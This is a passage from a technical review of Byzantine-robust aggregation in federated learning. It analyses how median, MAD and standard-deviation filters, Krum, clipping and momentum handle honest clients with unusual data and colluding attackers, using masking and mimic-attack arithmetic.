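| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping keeps every client but limits how much each can change the average.

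The test images were as unbalanced as the training images, so a model that recognised only the three most common digits would still score about 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the first three robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. A model can therefore reach 80% accuracy while failing almost completely on seven of the ten digits.

A median and standard-deviation filter averages many clients, so it should usually lose less than these rules, but a strict one can fail in the same way. In an example adapted from the same paper, eleven honest clients send −1 and ten send +1. The true average is about −0.05, but Krum and the median both return −1. If the clients within each group have the same score, the ten are 1.95 standard deviations from the median. A filter with a multiplier of 2 keeps everyone, but one with a multiplier of 1, the default in AlignIns and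 FedDAB, excludes all ten and also returns −1. The MAD is zero here, so a filter based on it would exclude the ten at any multiplier.

### How often filters exclude honest clients

Few papers count the honest clients that their filters exclude, but MASA does. Its filter excluded 1.5% of honest clients when the multiplier was 1 and 11.2% when it was 0.5. With 16 honest clients, that is an average of 0.2 and 1.8 exclusions per round.

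These averages don't show how the exclusions are distributed among clients. An average of 1.8 could mean that every honest client misses about one round in nine, which would do little harm, or that the same two clients miss nearly every round. In the hospital example, the false positive rate is only 10%, yet the model learns nothing about the rare disease. A useful test would therefore report the false positive rate for each client and the model's accuracy on that client's data.

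*FUSE* (2026) comes closer by reporting how often it rejects updates from the honest clients most at risk. It studies a form of federated learning in which honest clients multiply their updates by $F_i^q$, where $F_i$ is the model's loss on client $i$'s data and $q$ sets how strongly to favour clients with high loss. These clients then send larger updates, which can resemble an attacker's. FUSE rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the honest updates from high-loss clients, but its server needed a small trusted set of labelled data, which filters such as AFA don't use.

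*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines which hospitals robust aggregation harms, using data split by real hospital rather than into artificial clients. It compares each attack with a control run in which the attacking hospital doesn't take part. This separates the damage done by the attack from the effect of losing that hospital's honest data. The same control could show how much harm a filter does when it excludes an honest hospital.

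### Why no rule can always tell the two apart

Suppose ten clients each send one number and the server wants the average of the honest ones. Eight send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are malicious, the correct average is 0. If they are honest and two of the other eight are malicious, the correct average is 2/8, or 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it can't tell which average is correct. The best compromise is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 either way.

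Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. For any training algorithm, there are sets of clients for which the resulting model $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat{x}) - f^*] \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right).$$

Here $f$ is the honest clients' average loss, $f^*$ is its lowest possible value, $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A client's gradient is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and $\zeta^2$ bounds the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some fixed multiple of". More training doesn't help, because the limit comes from missing information. The limit disappears if there are no malicious clients or if all honest clients have the same gradient.

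Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) give a more precise limit in *Robust Distributed Learning*. They point out that no fixed $\zeta$ exists for some simple tasks, such as least-squares regression, because the disagreement grows without limit as the model gets further from the solution. They therefore allow it to grow with the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_H\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2 .$$

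$H$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $L_H$ is their average loss. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and $B$ limits how quickly it grows. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, an algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-2f-B^2 f\bigr)} .$$

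The example with ten numbers meets the second limit exactly. If the loss is half the squared error, then $\mu = 1$, $B = 0$, $f = 2$ and $G^2 = 0.1875$. The formula then gives 0.0078, half of $0.125^2$.

Under the first condition, differences between clients lower the share of attackers that a system can tolerate, from one half when $B$ is zero to one quarter when $B^2$ is 2. Allouah and colleagues tested four robust rules on MNIST with ten honest clients that each held a single digit. All four consistently failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports a similar problem on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data. With three of ten clients malicious, the worst-case accuracy of the competing robust rules was often about 10%, the same as random guessing.

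In the hospital example, $B^2$ is 9, so the limit is one in eleven. Adding one malicious client to the ten hospitals is enough to reach it, because only one hospital has data on $b$. If the malicious client sends updates as though $b$ should be −1, the server cannot use the other nine hospitals' updates to determine which of the two is honest.

However, the theorems concern the worst case and don't justify excluding unusual clients. When nobody attacks, the lower bound is zero, and plain averaging doesn't have this unavoidable error. But the server doesn't know whether anyone is attacking.

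Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way around the limit. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all the honest gradients are zero at the same solution, so $G$ is zero. They prove that training can then reach this solution despite attackers if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. They also found that $B^2$ fell as they made their network larger. But with 20% of clients malicious and $c = 1$, the condition requires $B^2$ to be below 0.083. In the hospital example, one solution already suits every client, but $B^2$ is 9, far above this bound.

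### The mimic attack

An attacker can exploit differences between honest clients without sending an abnormal update. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, every malicious client copies the update of the same honest client. The copies get the same score as the original, so a filter can't use scores to reject them and keep the original. To choose which client to copy, the attackers observe the honest updates for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which those updates vary most, and pick the client furthest along it.

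Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with all ten digits equally common and five of 25 clients malicious. The last column shows the results with a remedy called bucketing, in which the server averaged random pairs of updates before applying each rule.

| Aggregation | IID | Non-IID | Non-IID, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
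| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The attack hardly affected plain averaging, although the copied client's share of the average rose to 24%. It harmed Krum most, because Krum scores updates with close neighbours higher and so tends to select one of the six identical updates.

A median and standard-deviation filter has to accept or reject the six updates together. If it accepts them, the result should resemble plain averaging as long as the filter also keeps the other honest clients. If it rejects them, the attackers have gained little, since the filter would probably have excluded the original client anyway. The attack is therefore more dangerous to rules that select one representative update than to a filter with a wide range. The attackers must also see an honest client's update before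 sending their own, which is difficult if clients' connections to the server are encrypted.

### Mixing and clipping

Bucketing makes the server's inputs more alike, because the average of two clients' updates is usually less extreme than either. In the experiment with unbalanced digits and no attackers, it raised the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median from 80.4% to 95.6% and that of Krum from 89.9% to 93.3%. But one malicious client can spoil the average of its pair, so pairing can double the share of bad inputs. Scoring pairs also doesn't show which of the two clients caused a problem.

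*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) objects that random groups sometimes fail to reduce the differences at all, which attackers can exploit in those rounds. Its alternative, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. This improves the worst case but can almost erase a lone unusual client's influence. With ten clients and $f = 1$, the mixtures for the nine ordinary clients exclude the unusual client's update, so its weight in the average of all ten mixtures falls from one tenth to one ninetieth.

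Centred clipping did best among the robust rules in both of Karimireddy and colleagues' tables. Starting from a reference $v$, such as the previous round's result, it computes

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v\rVert}\right),$$

so no client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$. An unusual hospital keeps some influence, but so does an attacker. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that outliers can leave a bias, which grows with the share of attackers and with the differences between honest clients.

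They propose a hard cut-off that ignores any update further than $\tau$ from the current estimate. If 20% of clients are malicious and the estimate is already right, their formula sets $\tau$ to twice the root-mean-square distance of honest updates from their average. When nine of ten honest clients send identical updates and the tenth sends a different one, the tenth is three times that distance from the average, so the rule excludes it. The hard cut-off therefore removes the bias but can again exclude honest clients with unusual data.

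A server with its own data could make up for some of what excluded clients would have contributed. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) have the server filter updates and then train the model further on a small dataset. They recommend combining a loose cut-off with other protections. Training on the server helps a rare group only if the server's data include it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the server had 900 images, none of frogs, so accuracy on frogs would have been a good test of what happens to a missing group.

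### FedTether: reducing weight only for clear outliers

Al-Masri (2026) designed *FedTether* to behave exactly like plain averaging unless an update is clearly abnormal. The server takes the coordinate-wise median $m$ of the updates and computes each client's squared distance from it, $e_i = \lVert\Delta_i - m\rVert^2$. It then standardises these scores and turns them into weights:

$$s = \max\bigl(1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}(e),\; 0.5\,\mathrm{median}(e)\bigr), \qquad z_i = \frac{e_i - \mathrm{median}(e)}{s},$$

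$$\gamma_i = \exp\bigl(-2\max(0,\, z_i - 3)\bigr).$$

A tiny constant added to $s$ prevents division by zero. The server multiplies client $i$'s usual weight by $\gamma_i$, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A client up to three robust deviations above the median keeps its full weight. Beyond that, the weight falls to 37% at 3.5 deviations, 14% at 4 and 2% at 5.

The lower limit on $s$ protects honest clients when most scores are nearly equal. It guarantees full weight to any update whose distance from $m$ is at most 1.58 times the typical distance. But if the other hospitals are similar enough for the lower limit to apply, a hospital at twice the typical distance has a $z_i$ of 6 and keeps only 0.25% of its weight.

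In the main test, ten clients, three of them malicious, trained on CIFAR-10 data divided with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. The figures are accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Aggregation | A Little Is Enough | Reversed signs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
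| Geometric median | 60.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

FedTether was at or near the top against all three attacks. A version that adjusts the steepness of the weights each round did about equally well. When the server selected 20 of 50 clients per round, FedTether reached 60.1% under the first attack, compared with 61.2% for plain averaging and 22.5% for Multi-Krum.

The first attack was a weak version of A Little Is Enough, in which the malicious clients neither coordinated nor adapted to the defence. Plain averaging withstood it as well as FedTether did. This column therefore shows that FedTether avoided the losses of other defences, but not that it can stop a stealthy attack. Al-Masri leaves colluding and adaptive attackers to future work.

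Al-Masri attributes the other defences' losses to their treatment of honest clients with unusual data. But with data divided in the same way, the coordinate-wise median reached 71.3% under random noise (last column), close to the best result, so differences between honest clients can't alone explain its 49.2% under the first attack. The paper also doesn't report how often the filter reduced honest clients' weight or how accurate the model was for each client, so the method's main promise remains untested.

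### MinVar: weighting every client

Xu and Shu (2024), a separate group from the one behind LASA and AlignIns, object to "hard" filters, among which they include AFA. In *Defending against model poisoning attack in federated learning*, they argue that such filters can remove a client whose data are irregular but true. Their method, MinVar, instead chooses a weight $h_i$ for every client by minimising

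$$\sum_i \Bigl\lVert h_i\Delta_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k h_k\Delta_k \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

with non-negative weights that add up to one. In this formula, $\lambda$ isn't a threshold multiplier. It sets the strength of a penalty that keeps one client from receiving all the weight.

A small example suggests that MinVar can nearly exclude an unusual client. Nine clients send the same update of length 1, and a tenth sends one of equal length at right angles to it. The tenth client's best weight is 1.2% without the penalty and 6% with $\lambda = 1$, compared with 10% under plain averaging. How much influence an unusual hospital keeps therefore depends on the penalty, and an attacker who sent the same update would keep just as much.

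Xu and Shu tested MinVar on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10 to 20 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. With one attacker, accuracy stayed near its normal level of about 95% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. Bulyan, their main comparison, reduced accuracy on both datasets even with no attackers. Xu and Shu attribute this to Bulyan removing honest clients whose data differed from the others'.

With several attackers, Xu and Shu used a shift like the one in A Little Is Enough and varied its size up to ten standard deviations. MinVar did better against shifts of four to nine standard deviations than against shifts of one or two, especially when almost half the clients were malicious. An ordinary filter detects large shifts most easily, so MinVar was weakest against the small shifts that such a filter is most likely to miss. Xu and Shu show that malicious clients received weights near zero, but they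 judge the benefit to honest clients only by overall accuracy.

### FedDAB: making honest updates agree

Another approach is to reduce the differences before the server has to judge them. Zhang and colleagues do this in FedDAB by changing how clients train. Besides the usual loss, each honest client minimises a term that compares how three models represent the same training example internally. If $z$ is the representation in the model the client is training, $z_g$ the one in the shared model and $z_p$ the one in the client's own previous model, the first part of the term is

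$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z,\,z_g)}}{e^{\cos(z,\,z_g)} + e^{\cos(z,\,z_p)}} .$$

The first part is small when $z$ points in nearly the same direction as $z_g$ and away from $z_p$. The second part makes a similar comparison using distances. Zhang and colleagues measured the spread of honest updates on CIFAR-100 without an attack and found that the first part made the updates' directions more alike and the second part made their sizes more alike.

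They also tested how much the extra term helps the filter when 30% of clients were malicious. The table shows backdoor success rates on CIFAR-100, averaged over four attacks and two levels of difference between clients.

| Scores used by the filter | Usual training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.2% | 9.2% |
| Cosine similarity and signs of all parameters | 4.1% | 1.5% |
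| Cosine similarity and signs of the largest half | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The extra term helped every time, but by less in absolute terms as the filter's scores improved. Lower backdoor success doesn't show that the filter excluded fewer honest clients. Zhang and colleagues say that very low multipliers, such as 0.25 for the cosine score, removed many honest clients and left the model undertrained, but they don't give a false positive rate for the default multiplier of 1.

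When the clients' data differed much more, backdoor success stayed low but the model became less accurate. With 20% of clients using the BadNet attack on CIFAR-100, the share of triggered images that the model classified correctly fell from 42.8% to 35.9% as the Dirichlet parameter dropped from 0.5 to 0.1. This could have resulted from the filter excluding more clients or from the greater difficulty of training on such data.

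The extra term could also make honest clients' updates agree by reducing what their models learn from unusual data. The hospital with rare patients has a previous model that learned about the disease, but the shared model has learned nothing about it. The term pulls the hospital's training towards the shared model and away from the hospital's previous one.

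## Can attackers widen the range they are judged by?

In the earlier ten-client example, one extreme score widened the accepted range enough to hide another outlying client. If enough malicious clients send extreme scores together, the range can become wide enough to include them all. This effect is called masking, and statisticians have written about it since at least Hampel in 1974, according to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024).

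### Why moving further out doesn't expose a group

Suppose that all honest clients have a score of 0 and that a share $e$ of clients, less than half, is malicious and has a score of $D$. The median is 0 and the mean is $eD$. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

$$s^2 = eD^2 - (eD)^2 = e(1-e)D^2 .$$

The standard deviation is therefore $D\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, and the malicious clients' distance from the median, in standard deviations, is

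$$z = \frac{D}{D\sqrt{e(1-e)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{e(1-e)}} .$$

$D$ cancels out, so if the attackers move ten times further away, the accepted range becomes ten times wider and they are no easier to detect.

| Share of malicious clients | Standard deviations from the median | Standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 4.36 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 2.18 | 1.53 |
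| 40% | 2.04 | 1.22 |

With a multiplier of 3, the filter misses any such group larger than about 12.7% of clients, and with 2.5 it misses any group of 20% or more. With a multiplier of 2, it catches every such group that is a minority, because $e(1-e)$ is then below one quarter, where $e$ is the group's share of clients. The margin can be small, though. In AFA's random-noise test, three bad clients out of ten were about 2.2 standard deviations from the median.

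The last column shows how much worse an ordinary z-score does. A z-score measures distance from the mean, and the attackers pull the mean towards their own updates as well as inflating the standard deviation. A median filter is therefore an improvement.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, met the same limit in data on more than 600,000 disk drives. The drives worked in groups of 14, and no drive's usage was ever more than 3.474 standard deviations from its group's mean. The team that supplied the data blamed physical constraints, but the limit is arithmetic. If $k$ of $n$ values are outliers at the same point, their distance from the mean can't exceed

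$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}}$$

standard deviations, which is 3.474 for one outlier among 14. This formula uses the version of the standard deviation that divides by $n-1$. Measuring from the median raises the limit by a factor of $n/(n-k)$, to 3.16, 2.37, 2.07 and 1.94 for one, two, three and four outliers among ten. With this version, a multiplier of 2 therefore doesn't quite catch every minority. It can miss four clients out of ten, or 45 out of 100.

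For a fixed number of outliers, masking disappears as the sample grows. Chamness and Traylor say 55 values are enough for up to five outliers to reach four standard deviations, but their formula gives 86. Adding clients doesn't help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of them.

### How a loud client shelters quieter ones

Attackers can send different updates from one another. Suppose that 15 honest clients have a score of 0, four malicious clients have 10 and a fifth has 100. The standard deviation is 21.7, so a multiplier of 2 puts the cut-off at about 43. The filter removes the client at 100 and keeps the four at 10.

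Repeated passes are meant to solve this, but AFA raises its multiplier to 2.5 for the second pass. The remaining 19 scores have a standard deviation of 4.08, which puts the cut-off at 10.2, so the four attackers survive and AFA stops. Without the loud client, AFA would have used a multiplier of 2 on the same 19 clients, and the cut-off of 8.2 would have removed all four. Because removing the loud client loosens the limit for the others, attackers have another reason to use the tactic that Baruch and colleagues suggested, in which one client sends enormous values while the rest make small shifts.

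AFA eventually blocks a client whose updates it keeps rejecting, so the attacker loses the client that sends the extreme updates. Cosine similarity also stays between −1 and 1, which limits how extreme an update can appear to the filter. A filter that kept its multiplier at 2 in every pass would also remove the attacker's less extreme updates, but it would produce more false positives.

Yang and Imam found a similar problem in ArKrum's predecessor, rKrum, which estimates the number of attackers by splitting the sorted distances into two groups to minimize the squared error within them. When some updates were extreme, rKrum tended to underestimate the number of attackers. For example, if six distances are 1, two are 5 and one is 100, the best split puts only the 100 in the second group. ArKrum therefore removes extreme distances before making this estimate.

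Repeated filtering doesn't help if the first pass removes no updates. *A new graphical tool of outliers detection in regression models* (2007) quotes a warning that masking can hide even the most extreme value at the first step. A procedure like AFA then stops immediately. Rosner's test, which the US standards institute NIST describes as the generalized ESD test, instead keeps removing the value furthest from the mean and recomputing the mean and standard deviation until it has removed a preset number of values. It then decides how many of them were outliers by finding the last step at which the removed value was extreme enough.

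An example from Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (1993) shows the benefit. Eight of their ten numbers lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. These two are obvious outliers, but they are only 1.87 and 1.91 standard deviations from the mean. Rosner's test first removes 8.3, even though its distance of 1.91 is below the usual critical value of 2.29. It then removes 8.2, which is now 2.65 standard deviations from the mean. Because this exceeds the second critical value of 2.22, the test declares both numbers outliers. A single pass of a median filter with a multiplier of 2 would also have caught them, since they are 2.31 and 2.35 standard deviations from the median, but a multiplier of 2.5 would have missed them.

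Rosner's test needs an upper limit on the number of outliers and cannot detect more than that. *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (2019) found that a generous limit of 40% of the data led to almost no missed outliers. But the test missed a great many when they clustered just beyond the normal range, where a careful attacker would put them.

### Breakdown points

The breakdown value described earlier is often called the breakdown point. An attacker has to replace five of ten scores to push the median or the MAD beyond any bound, but only one to do the same to the mean or the standard deviation. Davies and Gather credit this finite-sample way of counting to Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983).

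Rousseeuw (2019) explains in *Robust Statistics* that a measure of spread can fail by exploding (becoming arbitrarily large) or imploding (shrinking to zero). An exploded spread makes the filter accept every update, while an imploded one makes it reject almost every update whose score differs from the median.

Some texts define the breakdown point as the largest share of bad values that an estimate can withstand, which is 40% for the median of ten scores. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) uses this definition. It proves that if adding a constant to every value shifts an estimate of the centre by the same constant, the estimate cannot withstand half the values being bad. This is because the good and bad halves could swap roles and the data would look the same.

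A high breakdown point doesn't mean that attackers have no effect. If honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a share $e$ of attackers can shift the median by up to

$$b = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2-2e}\right),$$

a formula that Rousseeuw gives for $\sigma = 1$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the normal distribution into the number of standard deviations below which it lies. The shift is $0.32\sigma$ with 20% malicious clients and $0.97\sigma$ with 40%. Attackers can stretch the MAD too, since the server has to go further from the median to cover half of all the scores.

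This lets us compare the two measures of spread when honest scores vary. With the standard deviation, the total variance is $(1-e)\sigma^2 + e(1-e)D^2$, and attackers at distance $D$ from the honest mean pass if $D - b$ is at most the multiplier times the square root of this variance. The table gives the largest passing $D$, in units of $\sigma$, for attackers who share one score in a round with many clients.

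| Share of malicious clients | Standard deviation × 2 | Standard deviation × 3 | Scaled MAD × 2 | Scaled MAD × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 3.9 | no limit | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 8.8 | no limit | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 49 | no limit | 6.7 | 9.6 |

Attackers can widen the range under either measure, but with the median absolute deviation (MAD) they can widen it only modestly until they make up nearly half of the clients. With the standard deviation, a multiplier of 2 still works when 20% of clients are attackers, but it is nearly useless at 40% unless the honest clients' scores are very close together.

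In MASA's experiments, a multiplier of 2 let in 95% of the attackers when four of 20 clients were malicious. The table shows that masking can't hide a distant group of that size from that multiplier, so the attackers' scores were probably within about four standard deviations of the honest mean, too close for the filter to separate them reliably.

### Where the MAD goes wrong

One weakness of the MAD is that it is zero when more than half of the scores are equal. The tool hyperfine, which measures how fast programs run, replaces a zero MAD with a tiny positive number, but any score that differs from the median then gets an enormous z-score. A floor tied to the typical score, like the one in FedTether, is safer.

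Attackers can narrow a range based on the MAD as well as widen it. Exact ties between honest clients are rare, but attackers can create them by copying one client, as in the mimic attack. Suppose six honest clients have similarities of 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. Two scaled MADs on either side of the median give a range from 0.82 to 1.00, which includes all six. If four malicious clients copy the client at 0.90, half of the ten scores are equal, the MAD falls from 0.03 to 0.01, and the range shrinks to between 0.87 and 0.93. The filter then excludes three of the honest clients and none of the attackers. With two standard deviations instead, it would have excluded only the client at 0.96.

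The MAD is also unreliable with few clients. Iglewicz and Hoaglin simulated samples of normally distributed values without outliers. With ten values, about 10% of the samples had at least one value more than 3.41 scaled MADs from the median. If the true centre and spread were known, fewer than 1% of samples would have a value that far from the centre. The cut-off had to be 5.08 with ten values, but only 3.92 with 40, to limit false alarms to 2.5% of samples. They suggest 3.5 as a general rule, which with ten clients would exclude an honest client in nearly one round in ten.

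The filter excludes more honest clients when their scores are skewed. Distances can't be negative and often have a long right tail. If honest distances followed an exponential distribution, a cut-off three standard deviations above the median would exclude 2.5% of honest clients, and one three scaled MADs above it would exclude 5.9%. Both figures would be 0.13% for a normal distribution.

Mahdavi and colleagues write that TinyGuard performs identically to plain averaging when nobody attacks, because honest clients' fingerprints lie close together. But the filter measures closeness relative to the other clients, so with normally distributed scores and their multiplier of 2.5, it would exclude about 4.6% of honest clients, or two of 50 in a typical round. Accuracy could easily stay the same without them.

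Their detection precision of about 0.80 is also hard to interpret, because 20% of clients were malicious in all of those tests. If precision has its usual meaning, about one in five excluded clients was honest. If they instead measured the share of honest clients among those the filter kept, a filter that excluded nobody would also score 0.80.

The statisticians who recommend the MAD mostly intend it to flag values for investigation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin present their rule this way, and they advise keeping outliers in an ordinary analysis unless someone has clearly established the cause. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that flagged points may belong to a different population and shouldn't simply be deleted. Someone measuring gear teeth can check the instrument, but a federated server usually can't look at the data behind an update, so it has to decide whether to keep the update from the flag alone.

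### When the reference is contaminated

In AFA, attackers affect every client's score as well as the range, because the server scores each update by its similarity to an average that includes the malicious updates. The median score may therefore be misleading even if it belongs to an honest client.

Suppose that all honest clients send the same vector $h$, of length 1, and that a share $e$ of clients is malicious and sends a vector of length $R$ in another direction $u$. The average is

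$$a = (1-e)h + eRu .$$

If $c$ is the cosine similarity between $h$ and $u$, the honest clients' similarity to the average exceeds the attackers' by

$$\frac{(1-c)\,\bigl[(1-e) - eR\bigr]}{\lVert a\rVert} .$$

The difference is zero when $R = (1-e)/e$, whatever direction the attackers choose. Every client then has the same score, so no multiplier can separate attackers from honest clients. Attackers who control 20% of clients need to send vectors four times as long as the honest ones. The factor is 2.33 with 30% of clients and 1.5 with 40%. If $u$ is at right angles to $h$, the average contains as much of the attackers' direction as of the honest one. If $u$ points almost directly opposite to $h$, the average is close to zero.

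If the attackers send even longer vectors, their updates agree with the average more than the honest clients' updates do. AFA looks for unusually high scores to handle this case, but that doesn't help when the scores are equal.

Real honest updates differ from one another, so attackers couldn't match their scores exactly, but they only need to come within the honest clients' normal variation. Recomputing the average after each removal doesn't help if the first pass removes nobody. Limiting the length of each update does help, because it stops a minority from balancing the majority's weight.

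A median is a more robust reference than a mean, which attackers can shift without limit. By the formula above, if 20% of clients are malicious, they can shift each parameter of a coordinate-wise median by at most 0.32 standard deviations of the honest updates. If the parameters vary independently, this shift increases the honest updates' typical distance from the reference by only about 5%. With 40% malicious clients, the increase is 39%.

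### Rounds with too many attackers

All these calculations depend on the share of malicious clients in the current round. AFA's assumption of an honest majority has to hold in every round, not just in the population. In the robustness experiments of Muñoz-González and colleagues, the server used every client that AFA hadn't blocked, so the malicious share never rose by chance. It sometimes will when a server picks a few clients at random from a large population.

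If 20% of the population is malicious and the server draws ten clients, the number of malicious clients follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{j=5}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\, 0.2^j\, 0.8^{10-j} \approx 0.033 .$$

Malicious clients therefore make up at least half of the clients drawn in about 33 rounds out of 1,000, and a majority in about six of those rounds. The chance of at least one round with half or more malicious clients passes 50% after 21 rounds. The chance per round is slightly lower in a small federation, because each malicious client drawn leaves fewer to draw. With 20 malicious clients among 100, it is 2.5%.

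The next table shows how quickly the risk changes for a large population.

| Malicious share of the population | 10 clients per round | 20 clients per round | 50 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16% | 0.0007% | practically zero |
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.26% | 0.0002% |
| 30% | 15% | 4.8% | 0.24% |

When most clients in a round are malicious, the median can come from an attacker, and the filter may exclude the honest clients as outliers. Switching from the standard deviation to the MAD doesn't help, because both rules use the same median. Unless the server also limits the length of updates, one such round can undo much of the earlier training.

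Masking needs far fewer attackers than a majority. With tight honest scores and a multiplier of 2.5 or 3, two colluding clients out of ten are enough, and at least two of the ten clients drawn are malicious in 62% of rounds. Drawing 50 clients does little to protect a filter with a multiplier of 2.5, since at least ten of them are malicious in 56% of rounds. Larger rounds help more with a multiplier of 2 and a standard deviation that divides by $n-1$. The attackers then need four clients out of ten, which happens in 12% of rounds, or 22 out of 50, which happens in about one round in 10,000.

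## Do small pushes add up over many rounds?

A filter that uses only the current round's scores can miss a bias that is small in each round but always points the same way. Suppose 50 clients take part in every round and ten are malicious. The honest clients' values for one parameter vary around their mean with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each malicious client shifts its value up by $1\sigma$. About 16% of honest values are at least that high, so the shifted values look ordinary.

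The ten clients move the average by $0.2\sigma$ per round. Random variation between clients moves it by about $\sigma/\sqrt{50} = 0.14\sigma$, sometimes up and sometimes down. Over $T$ rounds, the two add up differently:

$$\text{push} = 0.2\,\sigma\,T, \qquad \text{random variation} \approx 0.14\,\sigma\sqrt{T} .$$

After 100 rounds, the push has reached $20\sigma$ and the random variation only $1.4\sigma$.

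This overstates the damage because it ignores that later honest updates pull a parameter back toward its best value. If that pull removes 5% of the distance in each round, the parameter settles $0.2\sigma/0.05 = 4\sigma$ from its best value, with random variation of about $0.45\sigma$. Halving the step size reduces the random variation to $0.32\sigma$, but it halves both the push and the pull, so the bias stays at $4\sigma$.

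The server could find the malicious clients by averaging each client's updates over many rounds. After 100 rounds, an honest client's average is typically within $0.1\sigma$ of the honest mean, while a malicious client's is still $1\sigma$ away.

### The limit for rules without memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove a general version of this problem. They consider algorithms whose result would be the same if someone shuffled the updates among the clients in every round. Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median all have this property, and so does a median and standard-deviation filter that uses only the current round's scores. For any such algorithm, there is a training problem on which the expected error after $t$ rounds is

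$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f^* \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The limit for non-IID data had the same form, with the differences between clients' data in place of $\sigma^2$. Here the data are IID, so random variation alone gives the attackers enough cover.

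Karimireddy and colleagues write that any rule that ignores history "can be made to eventually diverge", but their theorem only guarantees an error that never disappears, not one that keeps growing. It also requires at least $4(1+\log t)$ malicious clients for $t$ rounds. If the logarithm is natural, ten malicious clients are enough for only four rounds, and 100 rounds require at least 23. Smaller groups can still cause a lasting bias, as in the example above, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

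Memory helps only if it links each client's updates over time. Centred clipping starts from the previous round's result, but its output doesn't depend on which client sent which update, and its accuracy still dropped significantly in a CIFAR-10 test under the A Little Is Enough attack. Even when memory does link each client's updates, the limit still applies if the attacker can use different clients in each round. In that case it applies to every algorithm, with or without memory.

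### Client momentum

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_{t,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_i(x_{t-1}) + \beta\, m_{t-1,i} .$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. The server combines these averages into $m_t$ by centred clipping, with its previous result $m_{t-1}$ as the reference, and then updates the model with a learning rate of $\eta$:

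$$x_t = x_{t-1} - \eta\, m_t .$$

Averaging reduces the standard deviation of honest random variation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$, which is $0.23\sigma$ for $\beta = 0.9$ and $0.07\sigma$ for $\beta = 0.99$. A constant malicious shift doesn't shrink, so to look ordinary, malicious clients have to make their shifts about as small as the honest variation.

The guarantee, leaving out constants, is

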